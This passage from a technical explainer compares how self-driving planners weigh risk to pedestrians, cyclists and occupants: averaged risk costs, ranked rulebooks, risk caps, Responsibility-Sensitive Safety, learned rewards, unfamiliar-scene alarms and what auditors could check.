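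A better objective alone did not produce better behaviour. Li and Okhrin also tested simplified policies, one without a memory of earlier observations and one without a training method that replays rare dangerous events more often. In five of six comparisons, these policies put others at higher risk under the ethical cost than under the ego-only cost. Dangerous moments are rare, so a policy that seldom trains on them may not learn the behaviour the cost is meant to produce.

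The risk calculation sets the collision probability to zero unless the car's outline overlaps the other road user's expected position. As written, the formula assigns no collision risk to a path that passes 10 centimetres from a cyclist, even though the cyclist might wobble. For pedestrians and cyclists, the calculation also uses their recorded future movements, which no real car could know, with some random noise added.

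The policy still behaved well in some scenes where passing distance mattered. On a narrow road with a queue in the opposite lane, the standard version tried to overtake a cyclist with very little room, while the ethical version stayed behind. The researchers selected this scene as one of four illustrations, so it shows that the policy can behave this way but not how often it does.

### More bystanders, less weight for each person

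All three groups divide total risk by the number of road users. Geisslinger and colleagues do this so that the size of the risk penalty doesn't depend on how many people are nearby. The division doesn't change the ranking of paths by total risk alone, because every path's total is divided by the same number. It does affect how a planner trades risk against delay, because the penalty for delay stays the same however many people are present.

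Suppose passing a pedestrian exposes only her to risk, at a level of 0.01. Waiting removes the risk but adds a delay penalty of 0.01. The table uses Geisslinger and colleagues' formulas with weights of 1 and omits the worst-off term, which does not shrink as the number of people grows.

| Road users, including the ego vehicle | Average risk | Average difference | Cost of passing | Cost of waiting | Choice |
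|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.010 | Wait |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.010 | Pass |

The pedestrian is in the same danger in both rows. The planner passes her in the second because the scene includes 18 other people whom the manoeuvre does not affect. These two terms therefore give each person less protection on a busy street, where a car should usually be more careful. The worst-off term or a strict limit on acceptable risk could prevent the pass, but the protection would depend on a weight or a limit that the researchers have not fixed. Adding up the risks without dividing would remove the problem, but the planner might then hardly move in a crowd.

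The published simulations don't show how often this happens, because none reports results by the number of people present. The Technical University of Munich, which developed the planner, said it had so far tested the planner only in simulation and would next try it on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023). The code is public, so anyone could check for dilution without a car by adding distant people to a recorded scene and measuring whether the planner passes the nearest pedestrian more closely.

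## Ranked rules, hard limits and fallback behaviour

Planners that share risk among road users still add risk, delay and comfort together, so enough saved time can outweigh a small risk to a pedestrian. Other designs are meant to prevent this by ranking the aims, capping the risk, or making the car slow down when it meets something unfamiliar, but all three approaches still depend on numbers that someone has to choose.

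### Comparing paths rule by rule

A rulebook is a set of driving rules in order of priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy used rulebooks to specify its cars' behaviour. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a path violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. If the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares paths on the top rule and uses lower rules only to break ties.

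Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane. The car can brake hard and wait, cross a solid line to get round the van, or squeeze past and scrape a parked car. The scores below are invented.

| Path | Injury to people | Property damage | Traffic rules | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three paths score the same on injury. The property rule eliminates squeezing past, and the traffic rule eliminates crossing the line, so the car brakes hard. It would do so even if the discomfort score were 4,000, because the method is designed so that comfort can never outweigh damage to somebody's car.

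Suppose the planner estimates that braking has a two-in-ten-million chance of causing injury, because of the driver behind, while crossing the line has a one-in-ten-million chance and squeezing past has none. Because the injury rule ranks first, the car takes the path that is certain to scrape the parked car in order to avoid a minute risk. Real paths almost never have exactly equal risks, so under a strict ranking the lower rules would hardly ever matter, and tiny errors in the estimated injury risk would determine what the car does.

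Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a tolerance to solve this problem:

rule score = max(estimated risk − threshold, 0)

With an injury threshold of one in a million, all three paths score zero on injury and the car brakes again. Choosing the threshold takes as much care as choosing a weight, because a fleet that drove 3 million kilometres a week and took a risk just under that threshold once per kilometre would injure about three people a week without violating the rule.

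Wongpiromsarn illustrates the method with a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Slowing down makes a pedestrian more likely to step out, because they may think the car is yielding. The top rule measures a collision by the square of the impact speed. Lane keeping ranks next, followed by traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other.

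| Path | Chance that somebody steps out | Collision score if somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 |
| Keep speed, move over 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 |

If the designer allows no risk of collision and no departure from the lane, the car stops for people standing on the pavement. If the designer lets it leave its lane by a metre, it moves over. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, it drives on as before. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best under every choice of risk measure and threshold.

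A rulebook, like a reward, can leave something out. The example draws on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, yet none of its four rules covers hitting another vehicle. The omission does no harm in the example, which has no oncoming traffic, but on a busy road, under the same rules, moving over would count as free of collision risk.

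### Rulebooks in benchmarks and real-time planners

The way a rule measures violations can change which path is better, even when the ranking of the rules stays the same. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) turns 19 driving rules into formulas for testing self-driving systems in simulation. One rule concerns the gap to other vehicles. Suppose one path comes 40 centimetres too close to a single car, and another comes 15 centimetres too close to each of four cars. The second path is better if the rule counts only the worst violation, and the first is better if it adds the violations up. *ScenicRules* offers both versions.

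The collision rules measure changes in kinetic energy, so hitting somebody faster counts as worse, unlike in most of the published rewards. However, the overall error value only records which rules a drive has violated. It gives each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it, and adds up the weights of the violated rules. Hitting a pedestrian at 5 km/h therefore adds as much to the total as hitting one at 50 km/h.

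*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype from Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, that applies ranked rules ten times a second. The planner's four tiers are safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. A strict ranking would require several rounds of optimisation in every cycle, so the planner gives each tier a much larger weight than the one below and solves a single problem.

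This brings back the weighted sum. The planner squares each violation, so small ones carry very little penalty. Suppose the safety weight is 10,000 and the comfort weight is 1. A safety violation of 0.01 adds a penalty of 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, while a comfort violation of 2 adds 4, so the planner accepts the safety violation. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge this and call their method a priority bias rather than a strict ranking.

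Other design choices also affect who bears the risk. The rules in a tier share one penalty, set by the worst violation at that moment, so a car already over the road edge can enter a pedestrian's safety margin to a similar degree without increasing the penalty. The planner tracks only three other road users for collisions, and it puts following distance in the lowest tier, below comfort.

In 150 simulated scenes based on real traffic, the planner complied with 16 safety and traffic rules almost as often as the recorded human drivers, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. Its compliance was lower on some rules, by 2.9 points on avoiding surfaces unsuitable for driving, 2.3 on speed limits and 2.1 on staying within the drivable area. The researchers say these losses occurred mainly in the hardest scenes.

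### A cap on average harm

Constrained learning separates the reward for driving from the cost of risk and puts a limit on the cost:

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

Here J is the expected total reward of policy π, D is its expected total cost, and η is the cap. Li and Okhrin used this method for their ethical policy, which put other people at far less risk than a policy with driving rewards alone. Training solves it in the form

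max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: J(π) − λ × (D(π) − η)

For any fixed λ, this is a weighted sum again, but the designer chooses how much total risk to allow and training finds the weight that achieves it. This helps because designers cannot easily guess a good collision penalty in advance.

But a cap on an average permits rare severe harm. If the cap is 0.01 units of harm per trip, a policy can meet it by causing 0.01 units on every trip or by having a one-in-100,000 chance per trip of a crash that causes 1,000 units. The average also doesn't show who is at risk. If one trip in 100 involves a pedestrian and the other trips are harmless, the policy can cause an expected 1 unit of harm on each trip with a pedestrian and still meet the cap. When the average is comfortably below the cap, λ falls towards zero, so the policy is barely penalised for additional risk.

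Separate caps for pedestrians, cyclists and occupants would address the second problem but not the first, because each cap would still apply to an average. Training methods can give rare disasters even less weight. For example, Chen and colleagues limit the influence of extreme negative events to keep training stable.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

Designers can instead limit the harm in the worst outcomes. The 99% value at risk is the level of harm that a path exceeds no more than 1% of the time. Conditional value at risk is, roughly, the average harm in the worst 1% of cases. Wongpiromsarn's pedestrian example shows how much the choice of measure matters.

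| Measure of collision risk | Keep speed | Slow gently |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| Value at risk, 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 22.5 | 175 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 225 | 175 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |

Slowing gently has a value at risk of zero at the 99% level, although it has a one-in-100 chance of hitting somebody. It also scores better on the last two measures, because the impact would happen at 13 m/s instead of 15, even though an impact is ten times as likely. A limit on the worst outcomes therefore has to work alongside a limit on how often they happen.

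Rare outcomes are also hard to estimate. If a planner checks a path against 100 randomly sampled futures, it has about a 90% chance of missing an event with a probability of one in 1,000. If the missed event is a pedestrian stepping into the road, the planner would rate the path as safe without accounting for that pedestrian. Designers can sample dangerous futures more often, but they first have to know which ones to include.

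### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. It defines safe distances and requires the car to respond properly when it no longer has one. The minimum gap behind another vehicle is

gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. The formula assumes that the rear vehicle accelerates at rate a during that time and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front vehicle brakes at up to b_max. A negative result counts as zero.

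Consider two vehicles that both travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear vehicle has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². The minimum following distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. The planner cannot shorten this gap to save time, which makes RSS useful as a check on a learned planner. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the designer assumes that the rear vehicle will brake at 6 m/s² or more, the required gap falls to 22 metres.

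RSS is meant to keep the self-driving car from causing a crash, which differs from minimising the harm in one. Censi and colleagues tested the difference with the planner of a research car. They made two vehicles suddenly appear to the planner about 12 metres away, both moving slowly towards the car, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

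Censi and colleagues say this ranking captures the idea behind RSS. It is defensible because the driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong. But a car that strictly ranked outcomes by fault would also choose a severe crash caused by someone else over a slight scrape that was its own fault. NAVSIM's scoring of at-fault collisions has the same weakness. Designers could rank injury first and use fault only to break ties, though the car would then sometimes hit an uninvolved driver to reduce the total harm.

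According to the RSS paper, no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because others can always drive into it. But a car can guarantee not to cause one, and if every road user followed the model, there would be no crashes. RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing, if it can do so without causing another. This requirement answers the objection that an RSS car would simply let itself be hit. However, it does not tell the car to choose the less severe of two unavoidable crashes, and it protects people only to the extent that their behaviour fits the model's assumptions about what is reasonable. A child who runs out faster than the model assumes may be hurt even though the car is not to blame under RSS.

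### Rewards learned from human preferences

Instead of writing an objective, engineers can learn one from people's judgements. Raters watch pairs of drives and pick the better one, and a model finds the reward that best explains their choices. A common formula is

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

Fitting a reward to raters' preferences addresses the difficulty of writing down everything that makes driving good. But suppose 60% of raters prefer a quick, close pass of a cyclist to a slow, wide one. The fitted reward is then higher for the close pass than for the wide one by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. A policy that maximises this reward passes closely every time, although 40% of the raters preferred the wide pass. If the raters judge the drives as passengers, the reward may hardly reflect what the pass is like for the cyclist.

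Censi and colleagues suggest learning only the lower rules, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, and ranking written safety rules above them. They claim that a car can then adapt to local driving without compromising safety, even if someone deliberately supplies bad data. This is true only of the harms that the written rules measure. For example, a car that learns to pass cyclists with a gap of 80 centimetres breaks no rule against collisions, but it could hit a cyclist who wobbles.

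### DriveVLM-RL and the missing collision penalty

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-language models, which process images and text together, to supply a reward during training. One model compares an overhead view of the traffic with two fixed sentences, one describing a clear road without car accidents and the other two cars that have collided. A detector also checks the camera image for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal. If it finds one, a larger model describes the danger in words, and the reward falls as the image matches that description more closely. The combined score sets a target speed, so the policy gets a higher reward for slowing down in scenes that look dangerous. The trained policy drives without any of these models.

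The researchers claim that the policy learns to drive safely even without a penalty for collisions. They tested this in CARLA by removing the penalty and retraining three policies, with three runs each. ChatScene-PPO uses a hand-written reward for smooth driving, and VLM-RL uses only the two fixed sentences about cars.

| Policy | Share of episodes with a vehicle collision | Collisions with vulnerable road users during training | Share of last 100 episodes with such a collision |
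|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 81% | 556 | 33% |
| VLM-RL | 17% | 608 | 34% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 23% | 476 | 27% |

DriveVLM-RL did best at avoiding vulnerable road users, but it still hit at least one in more than a quarter of its last 100 training episodes. Its total varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 176, so its lead over ChatScene-PPO could be chance. On the test routes, the policy completed 50% of its trips and had 0.2 collisions per trip, at an average impact speed of 0.69 km/h. The low impact speed suggests that it learned to slow down before hitting something, but these results don't show that it drives safely.

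Even without the penalty, the policy had an incentive to avoid hitting vehicles, because a collision with one ended the episode and the policy lost any reward it could have earned afterwards. Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not end the episode, so the experiment removed more of the incentive to avoid hitting them, although they most needed protection.

VLM-RL had the fewest vehicle collisions and the most collisions with vulnerable road users. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed sentences in its prompt, which mention only cars. If they are right, the wording of a prompt can favour one group as effectively as a numerical weight. The model that interprets the prompt may also introduce biases, since language models can copy human prejudices about yielding. Huang and colleagues do not report tests for such biases.

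Several other rewards in the comparison produced policies that avoided collisions by hardly moving. The policy trained with LORD, a reward that only describes dangerous states, drove an average of 4 metres per test trip and completed none of the trips.

### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

With its normal reward, DriveVLM-RL completed 57% of test trips in the simulated town where it had trained, but only 5.8% on average in four other towns. That was the lowest rate of the three policies tested there, although its collisions were also the slowest. The policy received the simulator's labels for everything around it, so faulty detection cannot explain the drop. A system that identified such places as unfamiliar could slow the car down or keep it from driving.

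Engineers can try to recognise unfamiliar inputs by training several networks and checking whether their outputs differ, measuring how far an image lies from the training images in a network's internal representation, or checking for low confidence. They usually set the detector to flag a fixed share of unfamiliar scenes, often 95%, and then measure how often it flags familiar ones.

If unfamiliar scenes are rare, even a good alarm for them will mostly be false. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the alarm goes off in 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes, it will catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar scenes and raise 4,995 false alarms, so only about 1.9% of its alarms will be correct.

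Companies do not publish such error rates for their vehicles, but research shows why the alarms may fail. An alarm triggered by uncertain detections cannot respond to a person the detector misses completely, and some detectors in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' 2025 tests missed up to 7.2% of pedestrians even with the confidence cut-off at zero. A system can also classify an unfamiliar scene as familiar, as SimLingo apparently did in Gerstenecker and colleagues' 2026 tests.

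A simple trigger can also go off too often. In DriveVLM-RL, the detector that activates the larger model was active in about 11% of frames in sparse scenes and 66% in dense traffic. That rate is acceptable for extra analysis during training, but a car that slowed down at every detection would spend most of its time in dense traffic driving slowly. The detector also responds only to listed object types, so it would miss a fallen tree.

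### When stopping does harm

Whether a car should stop for an alarm depends on where the car is. Suppose that, if the alarm is real, driving on will make the car hit the unfamiliar object and cause 100 units of harm, and stopping will always prevent this. Stopping is then worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds the expected harm of stopping divided by 100.

| Place | Expected harm of stopping | Stop if the chance of a real alarm exceeds |
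|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Fast motorway lane | 10 | 10% |

If 1.9% of alarms are real, the car should stop on the quiet street but not in the motorway lane. On the motorway, it would do better to slow down gradually, increase its distance from other vehicles and look for a safe place to leave the road. Stopping is also dangerous on a railway crossing or in rising water, and a car that stops in front of an ambulance may harm somebody far away by delaying it. But after a collision, moving can be worse than staying still, as it was when the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

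The car therefore needs several fallback manoeuvres and a rule for choosing between them that accounts for people it may have lost track of. If glare has blinded the cameras, for example, crossing a cycle lane to reach the kerb could endanger a cyclist the car can no longer see. The car also needs enough working equipment to carry out the manoeuvre it chooses.

Planners also need a fallback for when their own calculations fail. Hajieghrary and colleagues limit each calculation to 90 milliseconds and use the best answer found by then. If the calculation fails, the planner uses a fallback that does not react to new events. The failure rate was 0.58%, or about one failure every 17 seconds at ten plans a second if failures were evenly spread. One missed cycle matters little, but several in a row could leave the car following an outdated plan in a difficult scene.

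### What an auditor could check

The draft UN regulation requires a safety case, in which a company could claim that its planner never exposes a cyclist to more than a stated level of risk to save time, and then give its reasons and evidence. This makes gaps in the reasoning easier to find, but the company writes the claims and can leave out an awkward one. An independent auditor would therefore need access to the planner's objective and the freedom to choose tests.

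| Design | What the company would disclose | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weights and harm estimates | The indifference point for each pair of outcomes |
| Ranked rules | Order, formulas and thresholds | Whether a tiny change in estimated risk reverses the choice |
| Cap on average cost | The cap and the training scenes | Risk on trips with pedestrians, measured separately |
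| RSS | Response time and assumed braking rates | Whether a fully loaded car can brake that hard in rain |
| Learned reward | Who the raters were, or the text prompts | Whether the score changes with the person at risk |
| Alarm for unfamiliar scenes | Miss and false-alarm rates | Objects and places missing from the training data |

Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner records in every cycle how far it has relaxed each rule. After a near miss, an auditor could see whether the planner had entered a pedestrian's safety margin to avoid braking hard. But the log is based only on what the perception system detected. If that system missed the pedestrian, the log would show no violation, so the auditor would also need the raw sensor data.

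Researchers could test a single network without written weights by placing the car behind a slow cyclist in simulation and increasing the delay until it overtakes. They would then repeat the scene with a slow, unoccupied machine of the same size. If the car waits no longer for the cyclist, or leaves no more room when passing, it is apparently giving the person no extra protection. Measuring the risk of rare collisions would take many more runs. Even 30,000 passes without a collision would show only, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below about one in 10,000 per pass in those scenes.

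Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, rather than engineers, should set the most important priorities after a public debate, especially those about safety and liability, and leave the remaining choices to manufacturers. Wongpiromsarn's version would fit this division, since a regulator could publish a rulebook for judging what happened on the road afterwards, and each company would add the risk measures and thresholds its planner uses in advance. The thresholds would need the same scrutiny as the ranking, because a company could adopt the regulator's full ranking but set the injury threshold so high that the top rule almost never applied.
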